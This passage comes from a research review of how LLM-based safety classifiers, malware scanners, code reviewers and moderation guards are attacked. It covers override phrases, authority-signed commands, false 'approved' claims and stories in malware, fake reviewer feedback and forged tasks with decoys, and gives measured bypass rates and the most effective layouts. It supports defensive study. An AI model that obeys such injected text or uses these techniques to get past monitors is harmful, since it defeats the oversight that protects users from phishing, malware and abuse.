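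They also tried a note instructing the classifier to answer "no" to every question and rate the harm as zero. Neither this note nor the claims of approval or good purpose tested alongside it got more than 6% of flagged requests through any system. The five general-purpose models changed 4.8–8.6% of their verdicts on repeats of unaltered items, so 6% could be ordinary variation.

The set-up made these commands easy to catch. One of the questions was whether the message tried to make an assistant ignore its instructions, as an override command does, so a classifier had a reason to flag the message even if it found nothing else wrong. A filter that checks only for phishing would not have that reason. Li, Huang and colleagues tested phishing emails, but with forged approvals and other claims rather than plain orders, so their results don't show how well GPT-6 Astra or the GLM models resist a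 plain order in a phishing email.

The evidence on malware is more limited but similar. Override strings changed none of the 35 malware verdicts in the tests by Choi and colleagues. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a command that a malware author put in a real program, which the author had named Skynet. In June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded the program to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. The command told any model reading the code to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and reply "NO MALWARE DETECTED".

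Check Point gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued their analysis without following the injected command. The test covered only one sample, and the command was badly written, so the result is weak evidence of what a better command could do. The program looked unfinished. It collected private files but only printed them on the screen, and it set up resources that it never used. Check Point could only guess whether the author meant the command as a serious attempt, an experiment or a joke.

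### When the order appears to come from someone in charge

A command without a source gives the model little reason to follow it over the developer's rules. *Poisoning the Watchtower* compared plain commands with signed ones in security logs, which record network traffic and login attempts on a company's systems. Attackers control parts of these logs, such as the web addresses they request and the usernames they try.

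The study generated logs of attacks such as SQL injection and password guessing, and added a command to one field that an attacker could have written. GPT-4o mini then labelled each log. A plain order to ignore previous instructions and answer "benign" did not work on any of the 120 malicious logs, with or without defences in the prompt. When the order was signed as if by a security administrator or team lead, the model labelled 82 of the 120 (68%) benign. Three defences reduced this to between 15% and 33%.

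The comparison supports the idea that apparent authority matters. GPT-4o mini never labelled a log benign when it contained a plain command, so ordinary mistakes and extra text alone can't explain the 68%. But the signed lines could also claim that the company had already approved the traffic. The study didn't test the signature and the claim of approval separately, so either could have contributed.

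*Poisoning the Watchtower* suggests that the model may also have learned to resist the familiar wording, since "ignore previous instructions" is a well-known target of safety training. The study included a simulated analyst with behaviour based on earlier research. The simulation predicted that plain commands would succeed 92% of the time, but the observed rate was 0%.

Plain commands had some effect when GPT-4o mini wrote free text. Without defences, they spoiled 7% of its summaries, for example by making it leave out the attack, and led it to recommend no action or advise against escalating on 9% of malicious logs. The resistance seen in classification may come partly from the narrow task, since a classifier has to choose a label, while a summary can play down an attack without calling it benign.

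*LogJack* (2026) provides related evidence from AI agents that use cloud logs to fix faults. Models that noticed openly worded override commands consistently failed on disguised ones that cited fake internal procedures. Classifiers are only loosely comparable to these agents, because following procedures is part of an agent's job. Still, a developer who tests a filter only with the stock phrase could be falsely confident in it.

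### Older and smaller models

Large effects from commands are easier to find in older research. In Perez and Ribeiro's tests, GPT-3 printed an attacker's chosen sentence in more than half of the attempts, but it was writing text for various applications rather than detecting harm. In a closer case, the small judge model Selene Mini reversed most of its verdicts when Eiras and colleagues added fake judging rules, though those rules were longer and more specific than a single command.

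Other large effects come from attacks that contain more than a command. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) compared its own methods with an earlier "combined" attack, which succeeded on more than 95% of hate speech against at least one model. This attack includes an order to ignore earlier instructions, but it also imitates the end of the classifier's task and the start of a new one. Kanwat's tests suggest the imitation can matter much more than the order.

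Older models also made many mistakes without any attack. *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) tested 13 models on 1,442 harmful requests. For each request, the model judged one harmful reply and one harmless one. Claude 3 Haiku was wrong 7.7% of the time, GPT-4 Turbo 15.1% and the open model ChatGLM3-6B 50.1%, which is no better than guessing.

SG-Bench also tested jailbreak prompts, but only when the models were answering the requests themselves, so it doesn't show how injected commands change a verdict. Its results show that a model's resistance to jailbreaks is a poor guide to how well it classifies content. Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 7.4% of the jailbreak prompts, yet misjudged 43.0% of the ordinary replies. Adding three worked examples to the judging prompt reduced its error rate to 15.6%, so much of the problem was probably the judging task itself. High miss rates in older injection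 studies may partly reflect the same weakness.

Mou and colleagues also examined which words most influenced the models' output. When they added a jailbreak prompt, the influence shifted from the harmful request to the added text. An injected command could affect a classifier in the same way, reducing the influence of the harmful passage even if the model never obeys the command.

### A large effect on current models outside safety

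Newer models can still follow injected commands in other classification tasks. In news-sorting tests by Yao and colleagues, a note saying that editors had verified a particular topic changed the verdicts of gpt-6-luna, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash to that topic on 23–60% of articles. When the researchers added a sentence calling the topic certain and telling the model to give it full probability, the success rate rose to 99–100%.

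The models seem to have obeyed the note. Yao and colleagues chose the false topic at random for each article, and the models almost always returned it. A general distraction would have produced more varied mistakes. Another version of the note, which didn't mention probability, called the topic certain and ordered the model to choose it. That version worked on every article.

How the model ranks sources of instructions also mattered. Yao and colleagues gave gpt-6-luna two rules telling it to treat the article as data and ignore any instructions in it. When the rules came after the question, the stronger note still changed 33% of the verdicts. Putting the same rules in the system message reduced this to 3%.

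The missing rules can't fully explain the difference from phishing, because the prompt Hasan and colleagues used for phishing emails didn't contain such rules either. The note's strong wording may have contributed. Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash also ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so they chose a topic without first reasoning about the note.

Another possible reason is the subject of the task. A model looking for phishing can count an instruction to the classifier as evidence against an email that claims to come from payroll. The same instruction hardly helps a model decide whether a news article is about sport or business, and that model has no label for suspicious text.

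The effect also varied by model. In the main test, the same note changed 74% of the verdicts of Microsoft-Decision-1 and 11% of Jev's, both of which are built only to choose between given answers. To find out how much the subject matters, a study would need to give the same model the same kind of note in news articles and in phishing emails. Yao and colleagues tested only news and film reviews, so the near-total success of their note doesn't show how often it would bypass detection of harmful content.

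## Claims that the content is harmless or approved

A classifier that reads a false reassurance, such as a claim that a security team has approved the content, still performs the developer's task. It weighs the claim as evidence along with everything else it reads, and reaches the wrong verdict when it accepts the claim as true, even though the claim comes from the person whose work it is judging.

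Training a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text doesn't directly help here, since the text contains no instructions. A classifier also can't disregard everything an author states, because whether an email is phishing, for example, depends partly on who the sender claims to be.

### How a claim counts as evidence

Suppose the fake payroll email includes a line stating that the IT department has checked the link. In the earlier example, the odds were 18 to 1 that the email was unsafe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives

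new odds of harm = old odds of harm × p(claim | harmful) / p(claim | harmless)

Here p(claim | harmful) is the share of harmful emails that contain such a line, and p(claim | harmless) is the share of harmless ones that do. Phishers can easily add the line, and real payroll departments rarely include one. The fraction should therefore be above 1, so the claim should make the email look more likely to be harmful. The verdict changes only if the classifier treats the claim as more than 18 times as common in harmless emails as in harmful ones.

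Language models don't apply this formula explicitly, but it suggests how they could go wrong. In most of the text that models are trained on, claims that someone has checked something are probably true. A model that treats the line as equally reliable in a phishing message will give it far too much weight.

If claims work this way, one that explains the suspicious evidence should work better than one that only denies harm. Heavy repetition should backfire, because honest authors don't do it. Bare claims did perform poorly in the tests by Kanwat and by Li, Huang and colleagues described above.

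### Reassuring comments in malicious scripts

Cloudflare uses language models to look for abuse in the scripts that customers run on its Workers hosting service. In March 2026 its threat researchers found a script containing thousands of repeated lines, in several languages, under the heading "Notice to AI". The lines had no function in the program and were meant to persuade an automated reviewer that the code was safe.

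Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports two rounds of tests of this tactic. In the first, which used 2,700 model calls, the researchers put a block of safety claims at the top of code snippets of about 2,000 tokens. This mostly backfired, because most of the cheaper models became more likely to flag code with too many claims.

In the second round, the researchers used 100 scripts they had confirmed were malicious or abusive. They scattered the claims through each script as comments, which a computer ignores when it runs the program. They tested four cheaper models and three flagship models, which they did not name. They made 18,400 calls, or about 26 per script for each model, varying the number and language of the comments.

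| Scripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| All scripts, no added comments | 67.3% |
| Comments under 1% of the file | 53.3% |
| Comments over 25% of the file | 99% |
| Files under 500 KB | nearly 100% |
| Files over 3 MB | 12–18% |

Cloudflare concludes that a few subtle claims can get past a model, while a large number of them reveal the author's intent. This fits the Bayesian account, but file size could produce similar numbers. Twenty comments of 200 bytes each add 4,000 bytes, which would be 29% of a file with 10,000 bytes of code but about 0.1% of a file with 3 MB. Scripts with under 1% comments therefore tend to be large, and those with over 25% tend to be small. The models caught nearly all small scripts and few very large ones, whatever was in the comments.

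Cloudflare compared both groups with the average for all unaltered scripts. A fairer comparison would use the same scripts with and without comments. Cloudflare's breakdown by file size comes closer to this, and in one size range 20 comments *raised* detection by 4.9 points.

The results for individual models are more convincing because Cloudflare grouped them by the number of comments and used the same scripts throughout. One of the cheaper models flagged 90% of the unaltered scripts but only 67% after the researchers added 20 comments. With 100 scripts, a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. A run with 20 neutral comments would have shown how much of the drop was due to the claims in the comments.

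Other models reacted differently. With 1,000 comments, detection rose to 91% for another cheaper model and from 67% to 76% for one flagship model. A third cheaper model flagged fewer scripts when comments were added, and the number of comments made almost no difference.

The language of the comments also affected detection. At 1,000 comments, one model flagged 14 percentage points more scripts when the comments were in Russian, and described the comments as signs of social engineering. Some models treated Estonian comments as more trustworthy. These models evidently used the comments to infer what sort of person had written the code, which makes sense if they treat a claim as evidence.

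The low detection rate for files over 3 MB has little to do with claims that the code is safe. Cloudflare shortened 47 scripts to fit the models' input limits, which ranged from 376 KB to 2.8 MB. A file over 3 MB exceeds all these limits, so some models may never have received the malicious lines. Cloudflare found that models also missed malicious code that did fit, when thousands of lines of ordinary library code surrounded it.

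All 100 scripts were harmful, so the tests could not measure false alarms. Cloudflare mentions the risk that a model that flags scripts full of notes to AI might also flag a legitimate product whose developers had written long instructions for AI tools.

### A false story that fits the file

Tools for analysing malware often give a language model a summary of a program, including text from the file and the system functions the program uses. The malware's author controls some of this material. Choi and colleagues added a coherent false account of each program's purpose, without changing how the program ran or hiding its suspicious functions.

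The story led Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate 30 of 35 malicious Windows files as benign (86%), and 29 when the test was repeated. Override strings changed none of the 35 verdicts to benign. That result is a rough control, suggesting that neither random variation nor the mere presence of extra text explains the 30.

Like GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 rated none of these files benign. With the story added, it gave 15 of the 35 (43%) a verdict milder than "malicious", compared with 25 for GPT-5.5 Pro. As noted above, the 25 may overstate the story's effect, but this is much less of a problem for Claude, which rated only one file "suspicious" both with and without the story.

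Both models' stated confidence also fell on files that they rated malicious both times. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average drop was 0.074 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 0.019 for Claude. These drops are small and would matter mainly where analysts use confidence to decide which files to check first. A model's stated confidence also may not match its internal probabilities.

When Claude kept its "malicious" verdict, it often cited the story itself as a reason for suspicion. It pointed out that legitimate products rarely contain text excusing their behaviour to reverse engineers. Claude treated such claims as more common in harmful files than in harmless ones.

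A story seems to work best when it explains what the model can see. Choi and colleagues adapted theirs to 40 malicious Linux files, many of which resembled software for hijacking internet-connected devices, but it explained these files' behaviour less well than that of the Windows files. Gemini rated 16 of the 40 benign, while GPT-5.5 Pro downgraded one and Claude three. Gemini's bypass rate could be higher than 40%, because the 40 may include files it had not flagged even when unaltered. The Linux files also differed from the Windows ones in other ways, so how well the story fit may not explain the whole gap between the two sets of results.

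Small pilot tests also support this. When details in the file contradicted the story, the model treated the file as disguised malware. The more sceptical prompt mentioned above reduced but did not eliminate the story's effect on Gemini.

### Why studies of code review disagree

Companies also use language models to look for security flaws in source code. An insider who wants to get a flaw past the model can add a comment stating that the security team has already approved the code. Two 2026 studies of this tactic reached nearly opposite conclusions.

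In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) tested eight models on 100 short pieces of Python, JavaScript and Java code, each with one known flaw. Misleading comments in the code cited earlier reviews that had never happened, or protections elsewhere in the system that didn't exist. The table shows how many flaws each model caught without the comments but missed with them ("lost"), and how many it caught only with them ("gained").

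| Model | Caught without comments | Caught with misleading comments | Lost | Gained | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 | 1.1% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 | 16.7% |
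| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 | 22.6% |

Changes in the miss rate ranged from −5 to +4 percentage points, and none was statistically significant. Thornton concludes that these models resist misleading comments regardless of how well they find flaws.

The last three rows make that conclusion less certain. The models in those rows each changed between 22 and 29 verdicts, but the losses and gains nearly cancelled out. The comments may have helped on some flaws and hurt on others, or the models may give different answers from one run to the next. Thornton ran each test once, so the results don't show which explanation is correct.

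The scoring could also have hidden some successful attacks. A computer counted a flaw as caught if the model's answer contained a keyword for it, such as "SQL injection". If a comment denies any risk of SQL injection, a model might repeat the phrase while agreeing that the code is safe, and the answer would still count as a catch. This error can't occur in the version without comments, which has nothing to repeat, so it doesn't cancel out, although Thornton argues that scoring errors do because the same rule applied to both versions of the code. A check by hand of 14 answers to the more elaborate comments found one such case, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 20%.

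Thornton also tried the more elaborate comments, including forged review records and citations of real security standards, on 30 of the samples. They worked no better than the simpler ones. But most of the commercial models had caught all 30 flaws when there were no comments, so the flaws were probably easy to detect.

The other study, by Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), is also titled *ALIBI* but is unrelated to the work of Choi and colleagues. Wu and Nita-Rotaru studied C and C++ code that could crash because it uses a memory address without checking that the address exists. They tested four published systems for detecting such flaws, each built on a different language model. An attacking model wrote a comment, read the detector's explanation of its verdict and revised the comment to answer that explanation.

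| Detector | Underlying model | Bypass rate, one fixed comment | Bypass rate, adaptive comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | Qwen3 4B | 10.5% | 97.4% |
| VulnLLM-R | Qwen2.5 7B | 6.3% | 91.2% |
| Vul-RAG | GPT-4o mini | 2.6% | 95.5% |
| VulTrial | GPT-4o | 17.3% | 100% |

The fixed comment, placed next to the flawed line, stated that the address was valid. It did about as well as Thornton's comments, which had bypass rates of 1.1–22.6%. So the two studies largely agree about comments that the attacker never revises. They disagree mainly about attackers who adapt, but Thornton didn't test any.

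Adaptive comments succeed partly because the attacker gets many attempts. The attacker had ten kinds of comment and could revise each up to five times, for up to 60 tries. Wu and Nita-Rotaru counted a success if any try got a "safe" verdict. If a detector randomly cleared flawed code 5% of the time, the probability of at least one success in 60 independent tries would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The detectors do seem to vary between runs, as VulTrial caught 105 of the 125 unaltered flaws in one experiment and 98 in another.

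Luck can't explain the whole effect, though. On the first attempt, a one-line note written in response to the detector's explanation worked 32% of the time across the four systems, while the fixed comment, also one line, worked on 39 of 438 flaws (9%). This suggests that tailoring the claim helps even without repeated tries. An attacker who can keep resubmitting code until it passes can succeed through either luck or persuasion.

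Success rates also varied with the type of comment. After revision, comments written as a step-by-step security analysis succeeded 81.1% of the time, compared with 46.4% for comments that gave fabricated test results. One detector's output included the reasonable objection that passing tests might not cover every situation.

VulTrial's design made it more vulnerable. Several AI agents debate each suspected flaw, and one of them defends the code. In about 30% of the successful attacks, the agent looking for flaws still objected after reading the comment, but the defender cited the comment and persuaded the agents that made the final decision.

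Differences between the tasks may explain more of the disagreement. Thornton's samples were mostly 15–60 lines long, and ordinary scanning tools could find the flaws. A comment stating that a database query is safe has little effect if the unsafe query is on the next line. The flaws in the other study often depended on code elsewhere in the project, and the successful comments made claims about such code, which a detector couldn't check without seeing it. One of Thornton's results fits this explanation. The only sample on which the same comment fooled three models had a flaw in a multi-step authorisation process, where no single line is obviously wrong.

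Differences between the models are harder to assess. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested two small models and two systems based on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all weaker than the best models in Thornton's comparison. A stronger model might resist adaptive comments for longer. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which missed only a few of Thornton's flaws, was misled by the false story in 30 of 35 malware files, so a model that resists one claim can still accept another.

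An attacker also needs the right access. Wu and Nita-Rotaru assumed that the attacker could query a local copy of the detector without limit and read its reasoning. That is realistic for a detector that anyone can download. It is less realistic for an email filter, because phishers can't see its reasoning, although they could practise on a similar model.

### False feedback from a reviewer

In content moderation, a model's first verdict often goes to a human reviewer, who can send it back with comments. Someone who can send these comments can make false claims about a post without changing the post. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, tested this on two collections of social media posts. After the model judged a post, they gave it a fabricated reviewer's note arguing for the opposite label and asked it to judge again.

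Some notes contained only disagreement, while others gave reasons to read a hateful post as a joke or a quotation, or to see coded abuse in a harmless one. Lu and colleagues also tested notes that changed the rule for what counts as hateful. Such a change is closer to an instruction than to a claim, so the results for explanations alone are the better measure of false reassurance. The table shows the share of posts that each model labelled correctly in one of the two collections.

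| Model | Hateful posts, before | Hateful, false explanation | Hateful, explanation and changed rule | Harmless posts, before | Harmless, false explanation | Harmless, explanation and changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.7% | 67.6% | 56.1% | 90.1% | 74.9% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89.3% | 81.5% | 64.2% | 80.2% | 39.8% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.2% | 49.2% | 38.1% | 66.6% | 9.9% | 6.4% |
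| Gemma 4 E4B | 65.0% | 62.2% | 59.8% | 91.5% | 31.8% | 30.3% |

False explanations reduced detection of hateful posts in all four models. Detection fell by 36 percentage points in Qwen3 8B but only 3 in Gemma 4 E4B. Gemma was the most stable model but not the most useful, because it started with the lowest detection rate.

Most models were easier to push towards "hateful" than towards "normal". After an explanation and a changed rule, Gemma relabelled about 8% of the hateful posts it had caught and 66% of the harmless posts it had cleared. For these models, the greater danger is someone using false feedback to get other people's posts removed. However, Llama 3.1 8B was easier to push towards "normal", and GPT-5.1 lost slightly more accuracy on hateful posts than on harmless ones in the final test in the table.

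Safety training could explain why models accept a claim that content is hateful more readily than a claim that it is harmless, because it may have taught them to treat missing hate speech as worse than flagging too much. But the two sets of notes contained different arguments, and one set may have been more persuasive. GPT-5.1 wrote the explanations, and people checked that each one was relevant and argued for the intended label. They didn't try to make the two sets equally strong.

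Asking a model to reconsider may lead it to doubt a correct verdict, even without a new argument. In a further test, Lu and colleagues followed the false note with a neutral request to reconsider. GPT-5.1 didn't return to its original answers, and its accuracy fell by another 9–14%. A test in which the first request was also neutral would show how much of the first drop in accuracy came from the false claims.

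Identifying hate speech also takes more judgment than identifying malware. A reviewer who says that a post quotes someone else may be supplying context that the model lacks, and a good moderator would take that seriously. The model is wrong to accept the explanation when the post doesn't support it.

### False reassurance in real malware

Malware authors already use these claims. Cisco's security research group, Talos, collected 84 samples from four malware families between January 2025 and July 2026, all containing text meant to influence AI analysis. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) reports that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. The average across all techniques would be lower. The samples include commands as well as reassurances, so the 35% is not a success rate for false claims alone.

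The earliest of the four families, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its author added a comment telling AI systems that the file needed no analysis and only generated prime numbers. The script contains no code for generating prime numbers, so a model that compared the comment with the program could detect that the claim was false. The comment also did not explain the network connection that the script opens.

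Other attackers copied the comment anyway, and over the next 15 months Talos found it word for word in nine more scripts from at least four separate actors. Adding it takes almost no effort, so even a low success rate could make it worthwhile. The copying shows that attackers expect language models to read their files, but it is weak evidence that the comment works, since attackers may never learn why a particular file got through. *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Ferreira, 2026) describes malware that instead tries to make the model refuse to answer.

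Fetterman points out that text meant for a language model has to be readable, so defenders can always find it. Talos searches for such text with a tool called CAIRN, and one of its filters looks for text explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems (Fetterman, 2026, *Introducing CAIRN*). That filter should work well for FRUITSHELL's comment and Cloudflare's "Notice to AI". It would probably miss a false story like the one that fooled Gemini, because such a story can read like ordinary product information and need not mention AI. Talos's 84 samples may therefore leave out the most convincing false claims in circulation.

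## Text that makes the classifier judge the wrong passage

A classifier can apply the developer's rules correctly and still return a false verdict if it applies them to the wrong passage. A forged task causes this error, even if it contains no order to the model and no claim about the harmful content.

Developers usually label each part of a classifier's prompt to separate the safety question from the content under review. In many guards, those labels are ordinary text that anyone can type. Suppose the fake payroll email ends with lines that look like a second task for the same filter, with its own question about phishing and a harmless sentence about the office car park. The prompt now contains two tasks, and the model answers the later one. "Safe" is the right answer for the car park sentence, but the mail software applies it to the whole email and delivers the link.

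Kanwat calls this effect *target rebinding* and the harmless passage a *decoy*. Earlier attacks on chat models and agents had imitated the end of one task and the start of another. Kanwat applied the idea to guards in a blog post in September 2026 and a paper the following month.

### Which parts of the forged task matter

Kanwat's main experiment was the test on Shieldstral described above, with 75 flagged requests that no earlier experiment had used. Kanwat wrote down predictions and a test plan before running it. Adding a forged task lowered the requests' median score from 0.986 to 0.016. The guard cleared all of them, since the highest score was 0.469 and the threshold was 0.5. With a threshold of 0.1, 84% of the requests would still have passed.

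Kanwat also tested parts of the forged task separately:

| Text added after the harmful request | Requests cleared |
|---|---|
| Harmless filler of similar length | 0% |
| Command to disregard the text above | 0% |
| Forged instruction and question, no decoy | 0% |
| Labelled decoy, no question | 9% |
| Forged question and decoy | 100% |
| Forged instruction, question and decoy | 92% |

The decoy had little effect without an accompanying safety question, but that question didn't have to match the developer's. In a later test, 89% of requests got past the classifier with a generic safety question, compared with 9% with an unrelated question, so keeping the policy secret would offer little protection. Rewording the policy didn't help much either. Across eight versions, the median bypass rate was 99% and the lowest was 87%.

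### Misdirected or persuaded?

The forged text might make the guard rate the request as acceptable, or it might make the guard judge the decoy instead. In the first case, adding an order to disregard the request should help the attack. The forged instruction in the table above contains such an order, but it lowered the bypass rate from 100% to 92%.

The two explanations also differ on whether the decoy's content should matter. Kanwat tested 39 requests with the same forged layout, changing only the decoy. The guard cleared all 39 with a harmless decoy and none with a decoy that it flagged when judged alone. If the layout alone had made the guard answer "safe", it would have cleared all 39 in both cases.

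This comparison was exploratory. The planned version failed because the decoy Kanwat chose as "harmful" scored only 0.03 by itself. A larger test then used 40 decoys of varying harmfulness on 150 requests. Decoys scoring below 0.1 got 98% of requests past the classifier, and those scoring above 0.9 got none past it. The rank correlation between a decoy's score and its bypass rate was −0.84, where −1 would mean that a more harmful decoy was always less effective. Kanwat had predicted −0.8 or stronger, but the 95% interval (−0.93 to −0.67) includes weaker values, and a second set of items gave −0.78.

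The results for harmless decoys are stronger evidence that the guard judges the decoy instead of the original request, because the guard clears the prompt even though that request is still visible. The results for harmful decoys are weaker evidence, since a harmful decoy adds more harmful text and a guard that assessed the whole prompt would flag it too. Removing the labels while keeping the same words reduced the bypass rate to zero, so the words alone don't explain the effect.

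The original request still affects the guard's score. With the decoy that scored 0.03 by itself, the median score for the whole content was 0.71, and only 33% of requests got through. If the guard had scored only the decoy, all of them would have passed. The bypass rate fell to 15% when the forged task came before the request instead of after it.

In another exploratory test on Shieldstral, forging a task also worked better than forging a verdict. A forged task cleared 96% of 200 harmful items, while text imitating an earlier "safe" assessment cleared 6–19%. Li, Huang and colleagues tested forged verdicts on other classifiers. None of eight forgeries got a harmful request past Jev. On phishing emails, however, one forged verdict bypassed 24% of Jev's flags, and a combination of two forgeries bypassed 29%. The same combination bypassed 33% of GPT-6 Astra's flags. Forged fields that claimed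 only authority, such as an administrator's approval, bypassed 3–5% of Jev's flags. These attacks give the classifier false reassurance in a machine-readable format but no second passage to judge, so they neither confirm nor contradict Kanwat's explanation.

### Five guards, several weaknesses

Kanwat then built GuardRebind, a benchmark with harmful items from six public collections. It includes 52 variants of the attack, with three choices of decoy and question for each item. Four guards judged 600 harmful items each, and gpt-oss-safeguard, which Kanwat reached through a paid service, judged 200.

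| Guard | Miss rate, unaltered | Bypass rate, most effective variant | Bypass rate, variant chosen in advance | Highest bypass rate with a harmful decoy | Variants with a bypass rate over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 50.0% | 99.2% | 71.7% | 13.6% | 36 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 37.7% | 100% | 100% | 11.1% | 44 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 72.0% | 100% | 73.6% | 84.3% | 25 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 10.7% | 93.4% | 81.7% | 0% | 8 |
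| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 43.5% | 100% | 71.7% | 9.4% | 16 |

For every guard, at least one variant made it clear more than 93% of the items it normally flagged. Kanwat identified these variants only after seeing the results, so an attacker who had to choose one without testing would probably do worse. The variant chosen in advance, which imitates the guard's whole task, gives a fairer estimate of that attacker's success. But anyone can download these five models and test variants on them, so an attacker could also find the most effective one.

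Shieldstral's 71.7% is well below the 100% in the first experiment, although the forged layout was essentially the same. The benchmark's lower-scoring items should have been easier to get past the classifier, so the drop probably comes from the wider range of harmful content or from the change of decoys. The first experiment used the same decoy and question throughout.

The bypass rates also don't show how much harmful content each guard detected before the attacks, which varied widely. ShieldGemma already missed 72.0% of harmful items, so the most effective attack against it could reduce detection by only 28 percentage points. Qwen3Guard missed 10.7%. If it also missed those items under attack, its detection rate would fall from about 89% to 6%.

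At least one of the five guards, ShieldGemma, failed for some reason other than judging the decoy. One form of the attack made it pass 83.3% of its flagged items as safe with a harmless decoy and 84.3% with a harmful one. If ShieldGemma had judged the decoy, it would have flagged the harmful one, so something else about the added text must have disrupted its verdict.

Llama Guard 3 is sensitive to any text that comes last, as its response to harmless text above showed. Harmless text led Shieldstral to clear only 4.3% of the items it had flagged. A forged task could still raise Llama Guard 3's bypass rate from 41.2% to 100%. Llama Guard 3's prompt, like Qwen3Guard's, asks it to assess only the last user message. A guard that judges a forged final message is, in a sense, doing what the developer asked, so the wording of the task is part of the problem.

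Qwen3Guard was harder to mislead. In a small test on 40 flagged items, imitating only the conversation section of its prompt cleared 5, while imitating the whole task, including the policy and list of harm categories, cleared all 40. Filler of the same length cleared only 4.7% of items in the benchmark, so length doesn't explain the difference. Kanwat hypothesizes that each guard judges the most recent *complete* task, and that its prompt format determines what counts as complete.

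Kanwat released the benchmark, code and results, but no independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Why a separate system message did not protect the guard

Shieldstral receives its policy and the content it judges in the same message, while gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy in the system message and the content in the user message. The content can't change the system message, which OpenAI trained the model to prioritize.

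Even so, a forged task got all 30 AdvBench requests past the guard in a preliminary test. That version may have included an order, but a version without one still got 93% past the guard when the decoy was harmless and none when it was harmful. The guard therefore seems to have judged the decoy here too.

Separating the system and user messages protected the policy but didn't stop the attack, because text in the user message still determines where the passage under review begins and ends. Ranking messages helps a model decide which instruction to follow when two conflict, but a forged task can repeat the developer's question without creating a conflict. The guard then applies the policy to the decoy, so the attacker doesn't need to change the policy.

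The separation made the attack harder. Forged tasks with generic labels cleared only 2–13% of flagged items in the benchmark. The attack became effective when the added text imitated the model's own message format, so that new developer and user messages seemed to begin inside the content.

Whether an attack works can also depend on how the developer's code reads the model's output. When the content contained several forged tasks, gpt-oss-safeguard sometimes returned a separate verdict for each passage. Kanwat counted an item as flagged if any verdict was "unsafe", which gave two of the variants bypass rates of about 3%. Code that read only the last verdict would have missed earlier verdicts in which the model detected the harmful request, and those rates would have been 87–91%.

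Llama Guard 4, whose prompt has a fixed list of harm categories instead of a developer's policy, cleared all 29 of the requests it had flagged. But Kanwat didn't test whether it had judged the decoy. The forged labels may instead have broken the hosting service's formatting of the prompt.

### How models infer where a text comes from

Research on chat models and agents suggests why a model might accept a forged message boundary. Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to read a model's internal state and identify the role it assigned to text. They trained the probes on identical web text inside different role tags, so the examples for each role differed only in their tags. They then put users' messages inside tags for tool output. In four models, the probes still gave these messages a 76–88% probability of coming from the user.

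Ye and colleagues call this *role confusion*, and they found that it predicted how models behaved. They hid the same command to upload a secret file in web pages, using 212 different framings. Agents obeyed 2% of the time when the command scored as least like user text on the probe, and 70% of the time when it scored as most like user text. In another test, they added fake reasoning to harmful requests. This worked 61% of the time when the reasoning was written in the model's own style, but only 10% of the time when another model rephrased the same argument.

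One of the four models was gpt-oss-20b, which underlies the guard that Kanwat tested. It is plausible but untested that the guard inherited this confusion. If it did, it could have trouble telling a forged message from a real one.

Reserved tokens can be a stronger cue than style. Chat models use them to mark real message boundaries, and ordinary text shouldn't produce them. But if an attacker types the characters of such a marker, some servers convert them into the reserved token. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared markers encoded as reserved tokens with markers encoded as ordinary tokens, keeping the visible text identical. Using ordinary tokens lowered the success of attacks on agents by 39–66 percentage points in three of four model families. In the fourth family, Qwen3, the drop was at most about 8 points on the 8-billion-parameter model, where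 the visible text accounted for most of the attacks' success. It reached 18 points on the 32-billion-parameter model in attacks that tried to trigger a harmful tool.

This partly contradicts the idea that models judge a text's source mainly by how it sounds. It also gives the operator of a guard some control, because the operator's software chooses the encoding. The benefit may be small, though. Kanwat found that using real control tokens instead of ordinary labels changed the bypass rate on guards by −1.5 to +10.4 points. Many forged tasks work without reserved tokens.

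Two later studies found mixed support for role confusion. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) adapted the measure to two newer open models, scoring how much an injection resembled system text. This score distinguished successful injections from harmless inputs with an AUROC of 0.82 on Qwen3.6 and 0.80 on Gemma 4. For failed injections versus harmless inputs, the values were 0.63 and 0.76. But a measure of how far the model's attention had shifted from its original task identified successful injections better, with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.89. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) confirmed on gpt-oss-20b that role confusion predicts whether an injection will succeed. On Qwen3-30B, however, the role signal and the model's behaviour were not causally linked.

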